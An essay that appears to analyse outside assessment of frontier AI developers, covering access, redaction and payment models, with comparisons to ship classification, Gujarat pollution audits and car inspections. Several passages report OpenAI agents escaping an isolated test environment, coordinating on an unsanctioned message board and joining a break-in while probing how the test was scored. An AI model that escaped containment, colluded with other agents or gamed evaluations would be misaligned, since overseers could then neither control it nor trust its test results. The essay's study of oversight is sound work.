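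An assessor that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access to its models. Without access to frontier models, it has little to offer its donors, so losing access to one of four developers could hurt it much as losing one of four paying clients would. The threat may be somewhat weaker, because donors might rally to an assessor that a company had shut out for reporting honestly, something no shipowner ever did for a surveyor.

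### Who chooses what to examine

Classification societies decide when a ship is due for survey and which parts the surveyor must see. In these agreements, the developer has much more say. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, including time for the company to fix problems before publication.

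The November agreements give the assessors different degrees of freedom. METR will examine a single training run, but within the agreed access it will set its own priorities and design its own experiments. Transluce may use some of its own tests and ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how much the refusals mattered. OpenAI must also approve the individual staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for a company with secrets to protect, but OpenAI could also use them as a pretext to exclude someone it finds inconvenient, and an outsider would find that hard to detect.

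*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies seven questions that any such arrangement has to settle: its scope, how the assessor gathers information, how long it lasts, when it happens, the terms of engagement, what the assessor discloses, and where the assessor can take a serious concern. The paper recommends starting immediately with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends that assessment be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

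OpenAI's programme covers alignment best, since all four assessors will examine it in some form, and it begins to cover monitoring. None of the four will focus mainly on security controls and permissions, an odd gap for a company whose agents escaped a test environment meant to isolate them. The programme's assessments of six weeks and four months fall well short of continuous assessment. Apollo's two reports in four months would roughly match the recommended pace, but only while the pilot lasts.

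The arrangements for raising a concern are better. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. This provides much of the unfiltered communication with boards called for in the letter. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so going to it is most like a ship surveyor writing to the shipping line's directors. A surveyor's finding of a dangerous defect can go beyond the company, because the classification society tells the flag state when it suspends a ship's class.

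Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on information gathering. The letter asks for the same access that a company gives senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Von Arx told NPR that these conversations matter because employees tell an outsider what the outsider is missing. They will do so only if they feel safe. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by someone who helps AI whistleblowers, presents recent dismissals at OpenAI as a warning about self-policing. Whatever the merits of those cases, an employee who has watched colleagues lose their jobs may say little to an assessor whose contacts the company approves.

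### Who decides what the public learns

Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Under such a rule, a ship surveyor who heard about a cracked frame from the chief engineer could report it only if the owner signed a statement or the surveyor found the crack independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

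Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish results about such models. This restriction is more awkward because risks from internal use were the main argument for embedding assessors, and the public will learn nothing about them from Transluce's pilot. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee.

METR's work over 2026 shows that a formal right to publish may reveal little about what readers receive. For its early 2026 review of four developers, METR reported that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of Anthropic's internal assessment of its own risks. That review was done under older terms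 that allowed Anthropic to veto publication altogether, but Anthropic vetoed and redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

By early November METR had far better access and no longer faced a veto. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it redacted information that might help other developers go faster. This reason is plausible, because evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research is itself know-how that rivals would want.

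The three episodes fit together because the more an assessor sees, the more of it is secret. Deeper access therefore produces better-informed conclusions that outsiders are less able to check. In the reputation model, redaction lowers the chance that anyone will expose a mistaken or lenient verdict. The right to announce a redaction is valuable because readers can then see how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the verdict.

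### No rule book for a safe model

Redaction would matter less if AI had anything like class rules. An insurer doesn't need to see a ship's thickness measurements, because the rules set a minimum thickness for the steel and the classification society has certified that the ship met it. AI has no such limits for most of the risks people worry about.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on those tests. Most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants assessors to work more like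 scientists for now, producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other researchers could then judge the evidence and learn which assessors are good, and companies would find it harder to rely on a friendly assessor.

METR's experience at Anthropic shows that even people with deep access can lack an agreed way to interpret the evidence. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to put it together. Most of what would have helped outside scientists form a view stayed private.

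The closest thing to a rule is often one the developer wrote for itself. Anthropic, for example, sets an early warning threshold for the danger of models automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A developer's own threshold gives an assessor something definite to test, but the developer can also rewrite it, much as a shipowner who set his own corrosion limits could choose ones his ship would meet.

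In their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much an assessor's conclusion should be trusted.

| Level | What the assessment involves | What an assessor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems with some inside information, close to the best of existing practice | The company's claims about these systems held up in the tests, provided that what it supplied was accurate and complete |
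| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and attention to the whole organisation | The company's systems and practices matched its claims during the period, on evidence beyond its own statements |
| 3 | Deeper and more sustained checking, strong enough to address deception by the company | The claims are sound, and the company is unlikely to have hidden anything that would change the verdict |
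| 4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand determined deception | The claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat, which rival governments would need to know before relying on a treaty |

They recommended the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The upper two levels would need new methods. Transluce's six weeks of work on selected evaluations appears to be at the first level, and METR's work at Anthropic is probably moving towards the second. Neither arrangement would reliably stop a company that set out to deceive its assessor.

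These levels grade the assessment rather than the model, so a model could receive a level 4 assessment and turn out to be dangerous without the assessment having failed. AEF-1, a standard that METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use, likewise covers the conditions under which evaluators work, not the safety of the model. Both would help readers compare assessments and notice when a company has bought a shallow one, but neither specifies when an assessor should refuse to certify a model. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

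Nobody certifies frontier models the way a classification society certifies ships. Assessors publish opinions, which have no pass mark for a developer to lobby over. This removes one source of pressure on assessors, but it also means that a developer can receive a critical report and carry on, with no equivalent of a ship losing its class.

### Critical findings and invited guests

The best argument for these assessors is their published work. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Few companies would choose to have an outsider publish such findings. According to Cotra, the report included its methods and enough evidence for a careful reader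 to interpret the events about as well as she could, though it left out the investigators' prompts and code.

The August report is only limited evidence of independence, though, because the break-in was already public. OpenAI could not have kept it quiet and had something to gain from a credible account. A harder test is an unwelcome finding on a matter that outsiders could not have discovered. METR's view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the warning threshold comes closer. It contradicted Anthropic on a point of substance three weeks after the company had announced METR's new access. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, so the disagreement probably did Anthropic little harm. No assessor has yet published a finding that would oblige a developer to withdraw an important product, so nobody can be sure how a developer would treat an assessor that did.

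Altman promised assessors employee-like access in September, but in November OpenAI offered narrower scopes, approved contacts and no Slack access. Nobody could make the company keep the original promise, which supports critics who distrust access by invitation. Mowshowitz calls the agreements good news, with credible partners and valuable investigations, precisely because no one was forcing OpenAI to sign them. That is fair, but critics object that a company can also narrow access it grants voluntarily, and is most likely to want to when an assessor is close to finding something serious.

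Publicity gives assessors some protection. If OpenAI expelled one halfway through a pilot, newspapers would ask why, and the assessor's right to describe its working conditions would help it answer. Short contracts weaken this protection, because a company that dislikes a report can let the agreement lapse and invite someone else next time, perhaps without ever giving a reason. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that gives Transluce broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. OpenAI will therefore be deciding how much access to give Transluce at about the time it learns what Transluce thinks of its tests.

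## Other ways of paying for assessment

Ways of paying for an assessment differ in who bears the cost, who chooses the assessor, and whether the assessor's pay depends on the result. A shipowner both pays the classification society and chooses it, so it is hard to tell from the shipping record which of these arrangements does the harm. Other industries separate them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside expert to review a financial firm. The firm always pays, but the regulator can appoint the expert itself. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials, and they can't take an application to a more lenient reviewer.

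A certifier's pay can also depend on the result even if no contract links the two. For example, a classification society that refuses a shipowner a certificate loses fees if the owner takes later surveys elsewhere.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these terms comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

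Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

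The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit audits by private firms. The researchers left 240 under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to new terms:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
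- in the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the re-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the engineers re-measured a sample of plants audited under the old system. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73 percent at between 75 and 100 percent of it. The engineers found 59 percent over the limit and only 19 percent in that narrow band. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Under the new terms, false readings fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of the total.

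In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so better auditors do not explain the difference between the two systems. This matters for AI because the same few experts would probably do the work whoever paid them.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new terms (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four researchers' own research centre, reports a 28 percent reduction. Some of the reduction reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the effect to between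 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Nearly all the improvement came from less water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the regulator seldom punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, compared with more than 70 percent where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed. Honest reports on frontier AI developers may achieve less, because they rarely lead to such penalties.

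### What the experiment can and cannot credit

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, the central pool or the re-checks each contributed, because every plant under the new terms got all three. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts would do much alone. If plants could choose their auditors, an auditor paid from a pool would still gain from being known as lenient. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant.

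The evidence for the accuracy bonus alone is weaker. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new terms rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The bonus probably helped, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction, so something else that changed that season could have caused the rise.

The old system already had certification, a three-year limit on each auditor's stay and the threat of disqualification, but 29 in 100 readings were still false. If each plant picks its next auditor, rotation mostly replaces one auditor who has to please the plant with another.

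In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, with no say for the regulator or the auditors, and plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. Plants are therefore paying again, but they still can't choose their auditor. The experiment didn't test this exact version, but if the reputation model is right, it should keep much of the benefit. An honest auditor loses no business when a disappointed client can't leave, so even a small chance of exposure makes honesty more profitable than dishonesty, unless the plant offers a bribe.

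Gujarat had advantages that AI lacks. It had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and the engineers who did the re-checks came from institutions that never audited these plants. With only a handful of qualified AI assessors, a random draw could easily pick one without the right skills, and the person doing the re-check might be the first assessor's competitor or friend. Re-checks also require measurements that a second team can repeat, which is easier for a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks than for a judgement that the model is unlikely to deceive its developer. An assessor also needs time to learn how a developer works, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

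### Ship inspections for whoever bears the loss

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor. Oil tankers are nearly an exception. *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers* explains that oil and chemical companies began "vetting" the ships they chartered to limit their liability and protect their reputations. The company checks the owner, the ship's history and its record in port inspections, and considers a report by an inspector employed or contracted by an oil or chemical company. The usual scheme for oil tankers is the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE), run by the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF).

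A classification society that rejects a tanker may lose a client, but an oil company that rejects one can charter another. Even if the ship's operator ends up paying for the inspection, the inspector doesn't depend on the operator for the next job. The operator does keep some say over when an inspector comes aboard and for which company, because an OCIMF member commissions an inspection "in agreement with the vessel operator" (OCIMF, 2020).

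OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Conditions of Participation, Policies and Procedures* (2023) also has the companies that commission inspections monitor how long each inspector spends on board and how accurate the reports are. The programme's current version went live on 2 September 2024. According to the ship insurer West P&I, software now compiles a different set of questions for each inspection, based partly on the tanker's type and past performance, so a crew can't prepare for one fixed list. AI assessors have a similar reason to vary their tests.

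A ship's liability insurer may also send a surveyor to check the ship's condition, typically before covering an older vessel. Most of these insurers are mutual clubs of shipowners who pay each other's claims, so if a club accepts a bad ship, its other members help pay that ship's claims. The same idea has worked on land. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the inspection body TÜV. The owners paid the association, but because it also insured the boilers, it stood to lose money if it passed a dangerous one. Competition can weaken this incentive, since an insurer that inspects too strictly can lose business to one that doesn't.

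The number of accidents that all this inspection prevents is harder to establish. *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) found that some ships are inspected very often, and that more inspections were not necessarily associated with fewer accidents and could be associated with more. Inspectors tend to choose risky ships, so this is poor evidence that inspections do harm.

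*Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2008) examined how oil companies' vetting and governments' port inspections each related to a ship's chance of a later accident. In most cases, neither a detention nor the time between inspections made much difference. The reduction in risk was larger in South America, the Indian Ocean and Australia than in northern Europe, North America and the Caribbean. Knapp and Franses blame poor coordination. Port authorities and oil companies don't trust each other's inspections, so several of them may inspect the same ship within a short time, when there is little left to find. The study also shows that different inspectors' data can be combined to decide which ships to inspect, which many in the industry had believed impossible.

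This evidence points to a drawback of letting every interested party buy its own inspection, but it doesn't show that a customer's inspector prevents more accidents than a government's. The drawback could be greater in AI, where each additional assessor needs access to the developer's secrets and takes up its staff's time.

### A shared fund or a compulsory levy

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. A company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million each for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

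This would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with more work. But the proposal contains no legal duty to contribute, so a developer could still threaten to leave. Suppose four developers each supply a quarter of the money and one leaves after a damaging report. If the fund cuts every assessor's budget by the same proportion, the assessor that wrote the report loses 25 percent of its income from the fund, as much as it would have lost if the four had been paying it directly in equal shares. The other assessors also lose 25 percent, and may wish the report had been milder. The best protection is that leaving a public fund would attract more attention than letting a contract lapse.

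A large payment in advance would make an assessor more independent of the developer. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take the money back, and the trust holds the members' contracts. But the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, so the company still has influence over the board's future.

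Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay for assessment. A fund administrator would collect fees in advance, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee how assessors are chosen from competing bids. A company could object to an assessor's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. Assessors would earn their fees by completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto.

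The plan resembles the Gujarat package, except that a committee rather than a lottery would choose assessors, and their pay would not rise with accuracy. A committee can better match an assessor's skills to the job, but developers can lobby it. It makes sense not to tie pay to accuracy while there is no agreed correct answer to compare an assessment with. Assessors would instead have an incentive to be careful because quality reviews would influence who gets future work. Kalkar and Chowdhury, who proposed the plan, belong to Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems and might hope to earn money from such a fund.

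Neither the voluntary fund nor the levy existed in late 2026. Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November that the fund administrator and other bodies in their plan had yet to be created. Demand for audits may come before either source of funding, because an Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Unless lawmakers also change how developers pay for these audits, each developer will probably hire its own auditor. American financial regulation has also gone only partway towards collective funding. Public companies pay a compulsory fee that funds the board overseeing their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors themselves.

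A fund also does little about assessors' personal interests, because it only changes who pays their employer. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in frontier AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees often have to wait before they can sell theirs. An assessor may also hope to work for the developer one day.

### Governments and donors

When governments fund assessment, assessors receive no payment from developers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models at public expense. Developers can still put pressure on assessors if they are allowed to refuse access, and so can politicians who control the budget. For example, a minister who wants a developer to build data centres may not welcome a damaging report about that developer.

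Kalkar and colleagues would prefer companies to pay instead of taxpayers, because companies create the risks, know most about them and profit from the products. One compromise is to combine public and industry funding. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and its research and review committees work independently of both sponsors. A sponsor could hurt the institute by leaving, but could not quietly take control of its judgements.

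Philanthropy already funds some assessors, including METR. It lets them work without developers' fees, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support assessment on the scale they think necessary. Donors' own preferences could also bias assessments, since a donor who fears a catastrophe may be readier to fund alarming findings and one who owns AI shares has an interest in reassuring ones. Assessors can reduce this risk by having many donors and naming the large ones. Philanthropy may be enough while a few organisations do most of the work, but annual audits required by law would need steadier funding.

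### Insurers and large customers

An insurer that covers a developer's liabilities, like an oil company chartering a tanker, has reason to want an honest assessment, because it pays if the assessor was too lenient. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers offer substantial discounts to developers that undergo credible outside assessments. Much depends on who hires the assessor. If the insurer does, the arrangement resembles a charterer's vetting. If the insurer only asks for a certificate and lets the developer choose the certifier, the developer is in the same position as a shipowner choosing a classification society. A developer can also look for a less demanding insurer.

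Even an insurer that hires a strict assessor cares only about losses it would have to cover. Suppose an AI failure would cause $10 billion of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer's expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on an assessment, even one that would remove the risk entirely. Insurance can therefore pay for a good deal of assessment of ordinary failures but very little of catastrophic ones. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that the worst AI risks are unusually hard to insure, and argue that the incentive works only with strong liability laws.

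Insurance for assessors is also undeveloped. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based on interviews with people who assess AI systems, reports that the question of who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm is almost entirely unresolved. Insurers therefore have little basis for covering assessors' work, and anyone insuring a developer faces the same uncertainty about who would have to pay. So far, insurance seems to be a possible rather than an established source of demand for frontier AI assessment.

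Large customers, by contrast, already buy assessments. Chowdhury told Fathom about an automotive client that worried an AI system might distract drivers. No existing test covered this, so her company had to create one. Such a customer has good reason to want an accurate assessment before it deploys a system, though a manager who has already committed to buying the system may prefer a favourable one. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says customers can't really tell which assessors are capable of doing the work. According to Fathom, the largest companies call one of a handful of recognised names.

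These assessments mostly concern how a system performs in one customer's business. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies using other firms' AI rarely get the information they need from the developer to evaluate it properly. A hospital can't send an inspector to read a developer's training logs the way an oil company can send one aboard a tanker. It could refuse to buy until the developer let its inspector in, as an oil company can refuse to charter a ship. But oil companies have many tankers to choose from, and they share an inspection programme. A hospital acting alone would have only a few frontier developers to choose from, and if they all refused, it would have to buy without an inspection or do without a frontier model.

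## Changing certifier to get an easier result

Class-hopping means moving a ship from one classification society to another to escape a demand or an inspection. Transfer records don't show whether that was the owner's motive, and owners also change society for innocent reasons. A buyer may want the ship in the same society as the rest of its fleet, or another society may be cheaper or have more surveyors where the ship trades. CRS, the Croatian society, advertises for transfers by promising "a very reasonable pricing policy" and the individual attention of a small organisation.

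Competition between societies can produce leniency in two ways. An owner who dislikes a demand may move the ship to a society that won't make the same demand. Or the owner may threaten to leave, and the surveyor then accepts a temporary repair or the society's head office postpones a deadline. Transfer figures don't show these concessions, so a low number of transfers could mean either that societies are firm or that they give in before owners leave.

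### Competition on steel weight

The threat of leaving can also lead societies to relax their rules. A shipyard that can choose between societies has a reason to prefer the one whose rules require less steel. The 250 tons of steel in Somerville's complaint were less than 1 percent of the tanker's empty weight, but a yard building ten such ships would save 2,500 tons.

Some critics trace this competition back to 1960, when, they say, Lloyd's Register relaxed its rules and its rivals followed. A race to the bottom is plausible, but even if the critics have the order of events right, it doesn't show that the rules became unsafe. If Lloyd's Register had learned that its rules required more steel than a hull needed, its rivals would have been right to follow. To show a race to the bottom, critics would need evidence that ships built to the lighter rules failed more often, or that the societies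 changed their rules for fear of losing orders.

The societies' own later behaviour provides better evidence. MarineLink's *The Rules are About to Change* reports that societies had spent about $15 million since January 2002 on common rules for tankers. A Lloyd's Register manager said the aim was to end competition, "real or perceived", on steel weight. According to The Motorship's *A question of rules*, Lloyd's Register, ABS and DNV were writing the rules together so that a tanker's steel would have the same dimensions whichever society the customer chose. They would hardly have spent this much if they had thought the problem trivial, although the industry was also asking for sturdier ships.

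The common rules, in force since April 2006, largely removed this kind of competition for the hulls of new tankers and bulk carriers. They had much less effect on how strictly surveyors apply the rules to a twenty-year-old ship.

### The survey history of the Erika

After the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999, Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* reported the complaint that ships could "class-hop" too easily, since four societies had classed the Erika at different times. CPEM, the French commission that investigates accidents at sea, lists them in its *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*. The Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai classed the ship when it was built in 1975, followed by ABS in 1980, the French society Bureau Veritas in 1993 and RINA in June 1998. All four were members of IACS. The ship also had eight names, three flags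 and four managers, so some of the changes of society may simply have followed a sale.

By 1998 surveyors had known about the ship's weakest area for some time. Thickness measurements in April 1993 showed that vital parts of the structure had lost 10 percent or more of their steel. The No. 2 ballast tanks carried sea water when the ship had no cargo. In April 1997 Bureau Veritas found them in unacceptable condition, and the upper parts of several frames needed replacing.

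RINA learned of the ship's poor condition before accepting it. In February 1998 its surveyor spent two days on board in the Turkish port of Aliaga and found deck plating that had lost 18 to 68 percent of its thickness, as well as holes in the deck and cracked frames in a ballast tank. The access ladders were so corroded that the tanks were hard to inspect. The surveyor reported that RINA should not class the ship without major repairs, and the manager dropped a plan to transfer the ship in March.

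The transfer took place in June, as the ship's five-year certificate from Bureau Veritas ran out. Bureau Veritas extended the certificate by a few days so that the ship could reach a repair yard at Bijela in Montenegro, where RINA took over and carried out the renewal survey. An owner and a society should start planning such a survey almost a year ahead, but CPEM found that there had not been time. A contractor measured the steel at about 7,000 points, which CPEM considered too few for a ship of that size. The yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel, but some of the new deck plates were 14 mm or even 12 mm thick, compared with 16 mm originally. RINA gave the Erika its highest class, although its surveyor was not there throughout the work and its head office received the thickness measurements for analysis only in September, after the ship had returned to service.

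In November 1999 a RINA surveyor in Sicily noticed that beams supporting the deck over the Erika's No. 2 tanks had thinned, but nobody measured by how much. The surveyor asked for measurements and any repairs to be done by the end of January. RINA extended the ship's class until then, but the Erika sank on 12 December.

Some of the original plating and stiffeners recovered from the wreck had lost more than 30 percent of their thickness, and some welds had disappeared. The commission blamed poor maintenance and rapid corrosion. *Erika*, an account by the insurer ITIC, says court-appointed experts also attributed the loss to corrosion in the No. 2 tanks. According to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*, RINA's own investigation emphasised a crack low in the hull that was "misjudged and mishandled" over the ship's last 18 hours. Both explanations could be partly true,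 but RINA had an obvious interest in the one that put less blame on its surveys.

The Erika is a weaker example of class-hopping than the complaint suggests. The owner changed society on the manager's advice, which is little evidence of the motive, and RINA's first response was strict enough. RINA failed later, when it accepted an old ship in a hurry and checked the repairs too little.

RINA also lacked information. Its chief executive said, according to MarineLink, that all the Erika's sister ships had suffered structural problems, three of them serious, and that none of this history had been available to RINA. The commission found that the societies classing the eight sisters had not exchanged information about them. It recommended that a society losing a ship give its complete file to the next society. That would have helped with the Erika's own history, but a ship's file needn't include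 defects in its sisters. The commission therefore also asked societies to share information about serious problems across ships of the same type.

### Whether worse ships move more often

In *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff (2011) looked for a pattern of class-hopping in six years of port inspections covering 7,500 vessels. Port authorities consider a ship's flag and society when choosing which ships to inspect, so an owner might change either to attract less attention. Cariou and Wolff used bivariate probit models to estimate together whether a ship changed flag and whether it changed society, allowing for unrecorded causes that affect both.

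Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and society, and so were ships that had done so before. This fits the idea that owners were escaping demands, but it doesn't prove that the new society was more lenient. Old ships in poor condition may change hands more often, and the new owner may choose a different society. An owner may also leave just before a strict society withdraws class, and the next society may insist on the same repairs. The Erika, for example, would count as a bad ship that changed society, even though RINA had at first refused it.

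To test leniency directly, researchers could have two societies survey the same ship without knowing each other's results, much as the engineers in Gujarat re-measured the auditors' readings. If that isn't possible, a study could compare the later accidents of ships that changed societies with those of similar ships that did not. However, owners who change societies may also be more likely to neglect their ships, which could explain a difference in accidents even if the new society was no more lenient.

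Car inspections offer better evidence that competition makes inspectors lenient, because there are far more of them and the tests are standardised. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete by charging less for the test. But most also repaired cars, and an owner whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return the next year. By failing a car, a station could therefore lose repair work worth far more than the fee.

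Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the area and for each car's age, mileage and model. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so a rise of 0.07 points means that each additional competitor turned roughly one in every hundred fails into a pass.

A higher pass rate could have an innocent explanation, such as better-maintained cars in busy areas. Several further comparisons make this less likely:

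- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbours.
- The effect was about 0.25 points for cars built before the 2001 model year, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and close to zero for newer ones.
- Competition had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.
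- Stations in their first year responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

Nobody directly observed the mechanics cheating, and stations did not choose their locations at random, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all four results. The effect would probably be in the same direction for ships, but its size would differ because one client may bring hundreds of surveys and societies compete worldwide. The estimates also suggest that the first competitor has about three times the average effect, so customers can put pressure on certifiers even when there are only a few.

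### The transfer-of-class agreement

IACS members have tried to make class-hopping pointless by agreeing on what happens when a ship moves between societies. Accounts of when they did so differ, partly because the procedure has had several versions. The present one, PR1A, first applied to requests made from 1 July 2009, according to IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021). But CPEM describes the Erika's move to RINA in June 1998 as a transfer under an IACS agreement, so some version existed before the ship sank. IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025) lists PR1, apparently the predecessor of PR1A, as deleted in January 2000, and dates the latest revision of PR1A to November 2024.

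Under the 2021 revision, a transfer goes as follows:

1. The owner applies to the new society in writing and authorises it to obtain the ship's survey status.
2. The new society notifies the old one within two working days. The old society then has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and conditions of class, with their due dates.
3. The owner has any overdue work done. If the ship is under 15 years old, the new society checks the work against the old society's requirements. If the ship is 15 or older, the old society must check it.
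4. The new society carries out its own entry survey, even if the ship's records are up to date. For a ship under five years old, this is like an annual survey. For one of 20 or more, it has the scope of a full renewal survey.
5. The flag state has three working days to give instructions. The new society can then issue an interim certificate, and the ship can trade.
6. Within a month of the request for them, the old society makes its survey records available, including thickness measurements since the last renewal survey. The new society must review these before giving the ship full class, and then report what it did about each condition.

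The third step does most to stop class-hopping. The owner of an old ship with an overdue repair gains nothing by leaving, because they must still satisfy the society that demanded the repair. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* gives the same rule for ships of 15 years and older. The rule also weakens an owner's threat to leave, because the surveyor knows that a competitor can't waive the repair.

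However, a repair counts as overdue only if its deadline has passed when the old society receives the new one's request. Suppose a 16-year-old bulk carrier must have some frames replaced by 30 June. If the request arrives on 1 July, the old society has to check the repair, but if it arrives on 29 June, the new society can issue an interim certificate and check the repair itself. The deadline and the old society's specification still apply, but a different surveyor decides whether the work is good enough.

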